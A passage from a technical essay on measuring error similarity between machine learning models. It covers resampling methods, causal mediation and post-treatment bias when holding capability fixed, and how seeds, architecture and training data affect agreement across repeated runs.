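Overlapping pairs can make the adoption effect look more certain than it is. If one run of $b$ happens to resemble every other run, it raises $S(b,b)$, and nothing in $S(a,a)$ offsets it. The same run also raises $S(a,b)$, and in this balanced design the increases in $S(b,b)$ and $S(a,b)$ cancel exactly in the sharing effect. But real runs may be unusual in ways that don't cancel, for example by resembling only the other runs of their own recipe, so the safest method is one that doesn't assume an unusual run affects all its pairs equally.

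One such method is to resample runs rather than pairs. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both seeds and test questions, for measures of a single model's performance. A version for pairs could work as follows:

1. Draw five runs at random from the five runs of $a$, allowing repeats, and do the same for $b$.
2. Draw a new set of questions from the original set in the same way.
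3. Recompute the similarity of every pair of drawn runs, leaving out any pair that consists of a run and itself.
4. Calculate the sharing and adoption effects.
5. Repeat many times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

Step 3 excludes pairs that match a run with itself because they would inflate the similarity. Two draws from five runs are the same run a fifth of the time, and a model's similarity with itself is 1 if the score uses hard predictions. Including these pairs would raise an $S(a,a)$ of 0.50 to about 0.60. If the models also differ in post-training seed, Sellam and colleagues advise resampling the pretraining runs and averaging over the post-training runs within each. A researcher who wants to make a claim about data recipes in general, rather than two particular ones, has to resample recipes.

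Resampling only the training seeds or only the test items can make a weak result look convincing. Sellam and colleagues compared swapping pronouns in the training text throughout pretraining with swapping them only in a short additional stage, to reduce gender bias. Swapping throughout pretraining reduced the bias correlation by about 0.064 more. The $p$-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the test occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

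Another option is a permutation test. If the choice has no effect, the labels $a$ and $b$ are arbitrary, so we can reassign them in every possible way and see how often the sharing effect is at least as large as the one observed. With three runs of each recipe, there are only ten distinct ways to split the six runs into two groups, so the $p$-value can't be lower than 0.10, however strong the effect. The minimum falls to about 0.03 with four runs of each and about 0.008 with five. Aronow and colleagues point out that such tests don't provide a valid confidence interval.

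Their own method estimates the variance directly. For the average of $D$ pairs, it is

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_{d}\sum_{d'} r_d\, r_{d'},$$

where $r_d$ is how far pair $d$ is from the average, and $d'$ covers pair $d$ itself and every pair that has a member in common with it. Treating pairs as independent would keep only the terms where $d'$ and $d$ are the same pair. In an analysis of military disputes among 146 countries, allowing for shared countries raised standard errors by up to 1.8 times, compared with a method that already allowed for repeated observations of the same pair. Membership of the same international organisations was then no longer a statistically significant predictor of disputes.

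In Aronow and colleagues' simulations, this estimator was reliable with about 50 to 100 units. It would suit a leaderboard survey of hundreds of models, but ten training runs are too few.

### What repeated runs cost

Pretraining is expensive, so few experiments have more than a handful of runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the starting parameters. Each run used 256 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, which is about 15,300 processor-hours per run, or 153,000 for all ten. A factorial experiment with two architectures, two datasets and five seeds would need 20 such runs, or about 306,000 processor-hours.

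Even Madaan and colleagues' runs were small by current standards. The K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 100 times as many tokens. Compute is approximately proportional to parameters times tokens, so pretraining that model once took roughly 480 times as much compute as one of Madaan and colleagues' runs.

Researchers have made this trade-off for years. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models that *PolyPythias* later extended, estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and called this "ruinously expensive". Its developers trained one copy of each model instead.

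### Cheaper substitutes

König and colleagues judge substitutes for the full experiment by four kinds of validity, which they adapt from the social sciences:

- Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable, given the limited number of runs and questions.
- Internal validity concerns whether the estimate reflects a causal effect.
- External validity concerns whether the effect also holds for the recipe we care about.
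- Construct validity concerns whether the change and the outcome in the experiment are the ones the question was about.

Training smaller models preserves internal validity, because the researcher still controls the choice, and makes enough runs affordable for statistical validity. The main threat is to external validity. Small models can predict some properties of large ones very well. For instance, DeepSeek predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But several teams, including DeepSeek's, have found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same, which is a serious limitation if the data mix is the choice under study. Predictions have also worked best for pretraining loss and have been less consistent for benchmark scores. Shared errors depend on answers to particular questions, so how they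 change with model size may be equally hard to predict.

Small models may also have learned too little for their errors to be informative. After 210 billion tokens, Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. Two such models could agree because both tend to choose the same letter. When the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, accuracy rose to 37.5%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points. An experiment on shared errors should use a format in which the models perform clearly above chance.

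Researchers can also fine-tune an existing large model on some data as a substitute for adding those data to pretraining. This avoids the problem of scale but threatens construct validity. In an example König and colleagues give from privacy research, fine-tuning exaggerates how much private text a model would reveal. Fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, whereas pretraining typically uses each example once, and the model may soon forget it.

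Another problem with using fine-tuning to study similarity is that all the models may start from the same base, so the experiment measures only what the new data add. The effect might be quite different for two models trained separately from the start.

Researchers can also repeat only the end of pretraining instead of the full run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through training and finished it three times on different data. The average benchmark scores were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%. This method takes little compute and checks whether benchmark averages are stable, but it can't replace three full runs in a similarity experiment because the models share the first 90% of their training.

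Single-run designs save the most compute. They treat the documents within one run as the units of the experiment, for example by comparing how well a model predicts documents it was and wasn't trained on. Measuring the similarity of two models requires two runs, but the same idea could apply. A researcher could randomly assign thousands of documents, each a separate unit, either to both models or to only one, then test whether the models agree more on questions about the shared documents.

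The main problem with this design is interference between subjects. Every document changes the same parameters, so a shared document about one subject may also affect the models' answers about another. If shared documents made the models agree more on everything, the comparison would miss that part of the effect. The design also can't test the effect of architecture, because a model has the same architecture for every document in its training run.

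## Can capability be held fixed while similarity changes?

A controlled experiment measures the total effect of a training choice on similarity, including any effect that comes from making the models more capable. To isolate the rest, we have to treat capability as a mediator, something that the training choice changes and that in turn changes similarity. Researchers in medicine and social science have long tried to separate the part of an effect that runs through a mediator. This is difficult because assigning the training choice at random isn't enough to separate the two parts.

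### Total, controlled and natural direct effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the distinction with a contraceptive pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so its total effect on clots could be small even if its direct, chemical effect is harmful. The direct effect is easier to carry over from one population to another because, unlike the total effect, it doesn't depend on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant. For the same reason, the direct effect of a data filter on similarity could be useful to a developer whose models gain less accuracy from the filter than the models studied did.

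For a pair of models, let $a$ be 1 if both developers use the filter and 0 if neither does. Let $M(a)$ be the accuracy that their models then reach, and let $Y(a,m)$ be the similarity they would have if something set both accuracies to $m$. Pearl's definitions then give three effects:

- The total effect is $E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]$. Accuracy changes along with the filter.
- The controlled direct effect at accuracy $m$ is $E[Y(1,m)] - E[Y(0,m)]$. Both pairs have the same accuracy, which the researcher picks.
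- The natural direct effect is $E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]$. The developers use the filter, but each model keeps the accuracy it would have had without it.

Suppose the filter raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, each point of accuracy adds 0.004 to similarity, and the filter adds a further 0.02 whatever the accuracy. The accuracy gain then adds $10 \times 0.004 = 0.04$, so the total effect is 0.06. Both direct effects are 0.02. A developer who saw only the total might attribute the whole increase to the filter, although any other change that raised accuracy by 10 points would have produced two-thirds of it.

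The arithmetic is this tidy only because the example is linear. Suppose instead that accuracy matters more for models trained on filtered data:

| Average similarity | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| With the filter | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The total effect is now $0.38 - 0.30 = 0.08$. The controlled direct effect is 0.02 at 60% accuracy and 0.04 at 70%. The natural direct effect is 0.02, and raising accuracy without the filter would add 0.04. Those two add up to 0.06, and the remaining 0.02 appears only when the filter and the higher accuracy occur together.

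Which direct effect matters depends on the decision. A customer who will only consider models that are 70% accurate should care about the controlled direct effect at 70%. The natural direct effect matters to a developer who plans to use the filter to save compute by stopping training once the model is as good as the old one.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the treatment alone can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every subject receives both treatments in turn. A researcher who can also control the mediator can estimate the controlled direct effect by randomising both the treatment and the mediator.

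Researchers cannot set a language model's accuracy directly. To get a model with 65% accuracy, they have to stop training early, shrink the model or give it worse data, and any of these might itself affect similarity. "The effect of the filter at 65% accuracy" is therefore ambiguous until we know how the models came to be 65% accurate.

Pearl points out that the natural direct effect requires knowing what the same patient would have done without the treatment, and we can rarely test a patient twice under the same conditions. With models, a researcher can run the same training recipe twice with the same seed, once with the filter and once without, and measure both accuracies. But the two runs train on different text, so the shared seed makes them only partly comparable.

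### How adjusting for capability can create an effect

The obvious shortcut is to run the experiment, measure every model's accuracy and compare models with equal scores. This can go badly wrong. Let $T$ be a training choice that a researcher assigns by coin flip, and let $U$ be something else that varies between runs. Suppose capability is $T+U$ and a model's average similarity to other models is just $U$. If both $T$ and $U$ are 0 or 1, there are four equally common kinds of model:

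| $T$ | $U$ | Capability | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The choice has no effect on similarity, which averages 0.5 whether $T$ is 0 or 1. But only the two middle rows have equal capability, and there similarity is 1 for the model with $T=0$ and 0 for the model with $T=1$, so the choice appears to lower similarity by 1. A regression would fit these data perfectly, with similarity equal to capability minus $T$, so the researcher could not detect the error from its output.

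Suppose $T$ is a better optimiser and $U$ is a large amount of web text that most other developers also use. Both make a model more capable, but only the text makes it more similar to other models. If a model trained with the old optimiser is as capable as one trained with the new optimiser, it probably had more of this text. Comparing how similar the two are to other models would then show the effect of the text, even though the researcher meant to study the optimiser.

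Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that a comparison at equal values of the mediator has no causal interpretation in general unless the treatment leaves the mediator unchanged. In its example, an effective drug keeps some very weak patients alive, so the survivors who took it may be in worse health than the survivors who didn't.

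This mistake is common even among professional experimenters. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 conditioned on something the treatment could have affected. In nine of these, the article's own results showed that it had. They also show that the bias can have any size and either sign. In the simplest case, it equals the effect of $U$ on the outcome multiplied by the difference in average $U$ that the matching creates. In the table, the effect is 1 and the difference is $-1$, so the bias is $-1$.

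*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) distinguishes two results of adjusting for a consequence of the treatment. The adjustment blocks the part of the effect that runs through the mediator, as a researcher estimating a direct effect intends, but it can also introduce bias by other routes. In the filter example, adjusting for accuracy reduces 0.06 to 0.02, entirely by blocking mediation. In the table, capability has no effect on similarity, so there is no mediation to block and the whole $-1$ is bias.

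Measuring $U$ and adjusting for it too would remove the bias. Pearl's general version of this condition requires a set of background variables that accounts for the common causes of capability and similarity, with none of the variables affected by the choice or by capability. In a survey of released models, $U$ includes everything the developers didn't publish. A controlled experiment is much better, because $U$ may be little more than the seed. But if the choice adds 10 points of accuracy and seeds move it by only one or two, the two recipes will have no runs of equal accuracy to match.

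### Matching within an accuracy band

The main study to hold accuracy roughly fixed is *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021). The researchers trained or collected 82 models that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, and compared each with a single base model, a ResNet-50 with about 76.5% accuracy. Most of their analysis covers only the 50 models below, which had between 74% and 78% accuracy.

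Their measure, error inconsistency, is the share of images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. They also combined each model with the base model into an ensemble. When the two disagree, the ensemble usually outputs the more confident model's prediction.

| What differs from the base model | Models in the band | Error inconsistency | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters only | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
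| Training settings, such as learning rate | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

The most different model was ALIGN, which learned to match images with captions from the web. It was 75.5% accurate, and an ensemble of ALIGN and the base model reached 83.4%. An ensemble of the base model and a retrained copy reached only 77.3%, so the extra gain came from errors that ALIGN and the base model didn't share.

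Adding models with much lower accuracy could also improve an ensemble. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that had 82.9% accuracy, added only models below 78%, and reached 86.7%. The weaker models evidently got many images right that the stronger one got wrong.

ALIGN's errors are still correlated with the base model's, although Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors as becoming uncorrelated. Two independent models with these accuracies would have an error inconsistency of about 36.5%, well above ALIGN's 23.0%. Error consistency with the base model, where 0 means independence, is about 0.77 for the retrained copy, about 0.60 for the most different architecture, and about 0.37 for ALIGN.

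They also write that the accuracy band "guarantees" that the differences come from training methodology and not from some models being better. The figures they publish for each model let readers check this.

Error inconsistency can't be lower than the difference between two models' accuracies. The base model's accuracy is 76.5%, and the models compared with it score between 74% and 78%, so this difference is at most 2.5 points. That is far too small to explain the main result, a rise in error inconsistency from 8.5% to 23.0%.

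Even within a narrow band of accuracy, small differences in error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of two models gets right, can reflect differences in capability. Seven of the models in the band differ from the base model in their rate of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. As the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.7, accuracy falls from 76.9% to 74.5%, and error inconsistency with the base model rises from 8.5% to 10.6%. The share of images that only the dropout model gets right barely changes, from about 4.5% to 4.3%, while the share that only the base model gets right grows from about 4.1% to 6.3%. The rise in error inconsistency therefore comes from the dropout models' lower accuracy, not from an increase in images that only they get right. Lower accuracy doesn't explain ALIGN's difference from the base model in the same way, since ALIGN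 alone is right on about 11% of the images.

The categories also overlap. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues change the architecture, they usually change the training settings to suit it, and when they change the dataset, they change nearly everything else as well. The last row therefore reflects the combined effect of several choices. One of its four models, a vision transformer trained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet images, has an error inconsistency of 12.5%, which is typical of models that differ only in architecture.

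The two highest scores in that row, 21.4% and 23.0%, are for "zero-shot" models, which classify images by comparing them with descriptions of the categories and never train on ImageNet's labels. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested ALIGN with a final classifier trained on those labels. Its accuracy rose to 84.7%, its error inconsistency with the base model fell to 16.8%, and its error consistency rose from about 0.37 to 0.47. So part of ALIGN's difference probably comes from how it classifies images rather than from its initial training data.

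This version of ALIGN is too accurate for the band. The zero-shot version falls within the band because a handicap of about nine points offsets its much stronger pretraining. In the example with $T$ and $U$, two models also reach the same score for different reasons. Matching ALIGN and ResNet-50 on accuracy didn't make them comparable in other respects, and it made some differences larger.

Similarity can vary a great deal among models with nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy doesn't determine similarity. But comparing models within an accuracy band doesn't show which training choice is responsible for the variation, or how much each one contributes. The comparison therefore establishes less than Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suggest.

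### Matching on loss

Language models can also be matched by pretraining loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next. Loss falls fairly smoothly during training, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different stages. A researcher can therefore choose a checkpoint from each of two runs so that the two have the same loss. Matching by loss, unlike matching within an accuracy band, doesn't depend on finding lucky or unlucky runs, since almost any run passes through the required loss.

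Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used this idea to compare architectures and datasets, with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama (a transformer) and Mamba models from scratch on several collections of web text, and also used models that others had released. For each configuration, they plotted loss on one set of text against loss on another, or against loss on benchmark questions, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. If a training choice only makes the model better or worse overall, changing it should keep the checkpoints on the same curve. Otherwise, they should move to a new one.

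Changing the architecture barely moved the curve, and neither did changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once, or the optimiser's settings. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially. Some of the models with about 420 million parameters, compared after roughly 8 billion tokens, show why:

| Architecture | Training data | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU | Loss on PIQA |
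|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 3.73 |

FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, and C4 is a broader sample of the web. The two Llama models, one trained on each dataset, have the same average loss on general text but are not equally capable. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu is far better on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and somewhat worse on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same dataset have similar scores on both tests.

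Two models can have the same average loss on MMLU and still get different questions right, so models with matching curves can make very different mistakes. The matching curves therefore don't show that architecture has no effect on similarity once loss is fixed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call behavioural similarity an open question.

There is also evidence that architectures with equal loss can differ in what they do well. Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in *Physics of Language Models* that models like Mamba often reach a low loss early by memorising quickly, but do poorly on complex reasoning. He gave all the architectures the same extra component for passing information between neighbouring tokens, then tested them on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. Mamba and similar models could store about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but transformers could reason through two to four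 times as many steps.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used small models and common benchmarks, and one of their Mamba configurations never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Allen-Zhu found that even models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, could only guess at the simplest two-step reasoning problems. If neither architecture can reason yet, a benchmark won't show which would reason better. Matching on loss across architectures may be adequate for small models, but for large ones it could easily pair a model that knows more with one that reasons better.

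Loss matching also changes something other than the training choice under study. Suppose a model trained on filtered data reaches a loss of 3.0 after 50 billion tokens, and a model trained on unfiltered data needs 100 billion. The matched models then differ in both the filtering and the amount of training text. If training on more text makes models more alike in ways that loss doesn't capture, researchers using this comparison will wrongly attribute to the filter a drop in similarity caused by training on less text.

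A checkpoint from the middle of a run may also differ from a finished model with the same loss, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they used intermediate checkpoints in place of shorter runs because they couldn't afford thousands of separate runs.

### Regression adjustment

Surveys of released models usually adjust for accuracy with a regression, which changes what the regression estimates. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often when both were wrong, but their regression also included both models' accuracies. The 7.6 points therefore exclude any effect that a shared architecture has through accuracy. At best, they estimate the direct effect of sharing an architecture, not the change we would see if two developers adopted the same one.

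Even when the estimate is read as a direct effect, differences in training data that the regression leaves out could bias it. Using a single coefficient for architecture also assumes that the effect is the same at every level of accuracy. If the true effect were 0.02 for weak models and 0.04 for strong ones, as in the filter example, the coefficient would be an average of the two that depends on which models are on the leaderboard.

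Measurement noise is also a problem because regressions adjust for measured accuracy, which is only an indication of a model's underlying capability. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* lists adjusting for a consequence of the mediator instead of the mediator itself among the structures that produce unintended bias.

In the linear example, the true direct effect is 0.02. If noise makes up half of the variance in measured accuracy among models that share a recipe, the regression estimates that each point of measured accuracy adds 0.002 to similarity instead of 0.004. It therefore removes only 0.02 of the 0.04 effect that runs through capability, and gives an estimated direct effect of 0.04, twice the true value.

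Luck can have a large effect on training results at the scales academic researchers can afford. Allen-Zhu reports that changing the initial parameters or data order can move benchmark accuracy by two to four points for models with 1.3 billion parameters. If two recipes differ by two points on average, a pair of runs with equal scores probably combines a lucky run of the weaker recipe with an unlucky run of the stronger one. If the luck affects only the test score, the models' real capabilities still differ. If it affects what the models learned, matching runs by score again selects on $U$. Averaging over several seeds and using a larger benchmark both help.

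### Comparing whole curves

Comparing models at only one level of capability can mislead if the effect on similarity differs at other levels. Goel and colleagues plotted similarity against accuracy, but for released models trained with many different recipes. It would be more informative to train several models with each recipe, measure the similarity of pairs at many points during training, and plot one curve of similarity against capability for each recipe. In the filter example, the curves would differ in similarity by 0.02 at 60% accuracy and by 0.04 at 70%. Each difference estimates the controlled direct effect at that accuracy, provided that the way the models reached that accuracy doesn't itself affect similarity.

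The curves can also give the natural direct effect. When nothing else affects both capability and similarity, Pearl's formula reduces to

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_m \big(E[Y \mid a=1, m] - E[Y \mid a=0, m]\big)\,P(m \mid a=0).$$

The natural direct effect is the average gap between the curves, weighted by how often models trained without the filter end up at each level of capability. If half of those models finish at 60% accuracy and half at 70%, the effect in the example is 0.03.

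The curves have to overlap for this to work. If every finished model with the filter is more accurate than every finished model without it, the researcher must use unfinished models or extrapolate. The number of checkpoints can also give a false sense of precision. Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected between 200 and 800 checkpoints for each configuration, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so 500 checkpoints from three runs provide only three independent samples.

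Researchers could test whether the route to a given capability matters by varying the length of training, then training models of different sizes for the same length of time, and comparing the gaps. If the gaps agree, the route probably doesn't matter much. There is some reason to expect agreement, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models of different sizes fell on the same loss-to-loss curve. But their curves concern average losses, and the overlap between two models' mistakes could be more sensitive to the route. If the gaps disagree, there is no single "effect at equal capability", and researchers should report both gaps.

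### How fine should the match be?

Each of these methods needs a definition of equal capability, and one number is rarely enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with CLIP, another model that learned from images and captions. The version of CLIP in their accuracy band was within a point of ResNet-50 in overall accuracy, but it was better at recognising human-made objects and worse at recognising animals and other natural things. We could reasonably say that the two models have different capabilities, and that this explains some of the difference in their errors.

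A researcher could match the models on more scores, such as one for nature and one for human-made objects. This would remove some of the difference between the models, but it isn't obvious that the researcher should remove it. If CLIP's training data made it better at human-made objects, then the choice of data helped make the models fail on different images, which benefits a user who wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Matching on subject scores would show only how much the errors differ within each subject.

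Matching models' capability at the finest possible level removes the problem without solving it. If two models get exactly the same questions right and wrong, their error consistency is 1 however they were trained, and they can differ only in which wrong answers they give. A sufficiently detailed definition of capability can therefore count any overlap in errors as part of capability, much as a sufficiently rich null model can explain any pattern of agreement.

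Researchers can hold capability fixed only on a few specific scores, which they should choose before seeing the results. Overall accuracy is a sensible first choice for a user comparing models with similar scores, and a second analysis can use subject scores. Researchers should report the total effect alongside both analyses, because it is the only one of the three estimates that a randomised experiment can provide without assumptions about how capability and similarity are related.

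## Do random seeds and architecture change how alike models are?

Two runs that differ only in their seed show how much models vary when the developer has changed nothing of substance. We need to know this variation to judge how much architecture or data affects similarity. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a report on a fine-tuning project, compares repeating a run with a new seed to measuring an object twice to check a ruler's precision. The researchers had been comparing single runs of different recipes, which assumed that a second run of the same recipe would give the same score. When they varied the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that people usually quote.

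### Runs that differ only in their seed

Scores can vary little between seeds while the answers behind them vary a lot. *PolyPythias* measured both, on ten runs at each of five model sizes. At each size, it compared each new run's multiple-choice answers with those of the seed 0 run, using Cohen's kappa. This has the same form as error consistency but counts how often two models choose the same answer. Its chance level depends on how often each model picks each option. If both models pick each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

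Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. It fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. Accuracy was much more stable, and runs of the same size scored alike, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had spiked during training.

We can't tell from the final kappa of 0.5 how many mistakes the runs shared, because Cohen's kappa doesn't adjust for accuracy. On four-option questions, two independent models that choose wrong options at random would have a kappa of 0.11 if both were 50% accurate and 0.54 if both were 80% accurate.

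Kappa for these runs fell from 0.7 to 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Accuracy was improving over the same steps, which should have pushed kappa up. So greater capability doesn't always bring greater agreement, at least in small models early in training.

A likely explanation is that models early in training all rely on the same simple statistics, such as how common each word is, and that different runs later learn somewhat different things. *PolyPythias* also compared each run with its own final version, and the result fits this explanation. At step 1,000, a run agreed with its final version at a kappa of only about 0.5, so its answers were closer to those of other runs at the same stage than to its own final answers.

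These results have two limitations. Every comparison at a given size used the same seed-0 run as its reference, so an unusual reference run would have lowered all the scores for that size. On four of the eight tests, including ARC-Challenge, models of every size did no better than guessing, so agreement on those tests is weak evidence of shared knowledge.

Some mistakes appear whatever the seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine runs of the 160-million-parameter model. Three changed the whole seed, three changed only the order of the data, and three changed only the starting parameters. All nine went through a phase of scoring below chance on a task with a repeated name in the prompt. At the lowest point their accuracy averaged 27.7%, though it was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name improved accuracy in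 every run. The seed affected how badly a model did, but every run made the mistake, so during that phase a second run of this recipe would have been a poor way to catch it in the first.

### Repeated runs with 7 billion parameters

The ten runs by Madaan and colleagues are much larger and differ only in their starting parameters. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the runs averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.21 points. On COPA, which has only 100 questions, they averaged 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.15 points.

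Madaan and colleagues reported scores but not how often two runs gave the same answers, though the spread of the scores suggests how consistent the runs were. If every run had the same chance of getting each question right, independently of its other answers, scores on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions would have a standard deviation of 0.46 points. The observed spread is less than half of that, as we would expect if most questions were reliably easy or reliably hard for models trained with this recipe.

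Eckhardt and Lee's model of coincident failures turns this into a rough estimate. Let $a$ be the average accuracy, $N$ the number of questions and $V$ the variance of the scores across seeds. If a run's luck on one question is unrelated to its luck on the others, the correlation between two runs' errors is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{N V}{a(1-a)}.$$

This gives about 0.79 for HellaSwag and 0.69 for ARC-Challenge. I would treat both as rough, because the standard deviations come from ten runs and are averaged over 21 checkpoints. Using the standard deviation at the final checkpoint alone, 0.12 points, would give 0.93 for HellaSwag.

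The assumption about luck can also fail. For TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, the same formula gives only 0.06. A more likely explanation than independent errors is that some runs were better than others across the whole test, which spreads the scores and makes the formula's result too low. The multiple-choice results suggest that 7-billion-parameter runs of one recipe share most of their errors, but only comparing the runs' answers question by question could confirm this.

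### The same seed can still give different models

Some of the randomness in training comes from the hardware, not the seed. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because they round the results, the totals can differ slightly. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

Software can't fully control the randomness in training, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains. In one case it describes, two models shared a training procedure and a software seed, and therefore the same training examples. Their patterns of outcomes should have been identical but only roughly overlapped. When Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of language models with the same seed, code and settings, the models also diverged.

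Hardware noise matters most for experiments that reuse a seed across two recipes to make the comparison more precise. Part of the difference between the two models would have appeared even if the researcher had run the first recipe twice with the same seed. Comparisons that average over independent runs already include hardware noise, so they need no extra correction.

### Falcon's Mamba model and its transformer relatives

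Researchers who compare architectures using released models usually have only one run of each, so they can't measure the seed's contribution. That is true of the small Falcon comparison by Goel and colleagues. In full, their CAPA scores were:

| Pair | Shared | Without post-training | Tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | Developer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
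| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | Architecture class | 0.024–0.042 | 0.158–0.173 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | Neither | 0.011–0.017 | 0.058–0.067 |

The second and third rows differ in which Falcon model they use. Replacing Falcon's Mamba model with its transformer raises similarity to the outside models by 0.01 to 0.03 before post-training and by about 0.10 after. Tuning a model to follow instructions doesn't change its architecture, so architecture alone can't explain why the gap grew. Perhaps the two Falcon models received different tuning, or tuning affects the two architectures differently. The transformer may also have become more confident, which can raise CAPA even if its answers stay the same.

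The result is steadier in the first and third rows, where Falcon's Mamba model is closer to Falcon's transformer than to the outside models by about 0.05, both before and after tuning. Shared training data could explain this, but the Falcon models may have other things in common that the outside models lack.

The comparison only partly controls for accuracy. Goel and colleagues chose Llama and Mistral models within 5% of the Mamba model's accuracy, but they don't report matching the Falcon transformer in the same way. The outside models also differ from the Falcon models in training data, family and fine-tuning. Differences in similarity as small as 0.01 to 0.03 might also disappear with a different random seed.

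### Three architectures trained on the same text

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, removed most of these differences by training their own models. They used three architectures: a transformer, Mamba and RWKV, which is a modern recurrent network. The models had between 130 and 169 million parameters. All three architectures split text into tokens in the same way and were trained on the same passages at the same steps, for about 2 billion tokens. They trained each architecture with the same six seeds, for a total of 18 models.

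They then recorded the probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences outside its training data. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models shared an architecture. Sharing an architecture can therefore have raised the correlation by at most 0.07, since no correlation can exceed 1.

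This result is causal because the researchers chose each run's architecture. It measures the total effect of architecture after equal amounts of training, without matching the models on capability. A small total effect could result from a direct effect and a capability effect that cancel out, but nothing in the study suggests that they do.

The more serious limitation is that a few simple properties of the text can produce a high correlation. Michaelov and colleagues analysed 1,418 checkpoints, including their own models, the Pythia and PolyPythias models, and several versions of GPT-2. They predicted each model's word probabilities from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. At best, these explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model.

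The 98% figure comes from a brief stage early in training. At first, all the models' predictions increasingly follow word frequency, and the three quantities explain the most variance during this stage. The influence of word frequency then falls as that of longer word sequences rises, and finally both level off. By the end of training, the three quantities explain less of the variance, but still at least half, even in the largest model (12 billion parameters). Every architecture goes through these stages in the same order, but not always at the same training step.

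If two models have learned the same word statistics, their probabilities will be strongly correlated whatever else they have learned. If these statistics accounted for 70% of the variance in both models, in exactly the same way, the correlation would be 0.70 even if everything else were unrelated. For the correlation to reach 0.93, the remaining parts would have to correlate at about 0.77. So the models probably share more than simple statistics, but the correlation between their remaining parts is probably considerably lower than 0.93.

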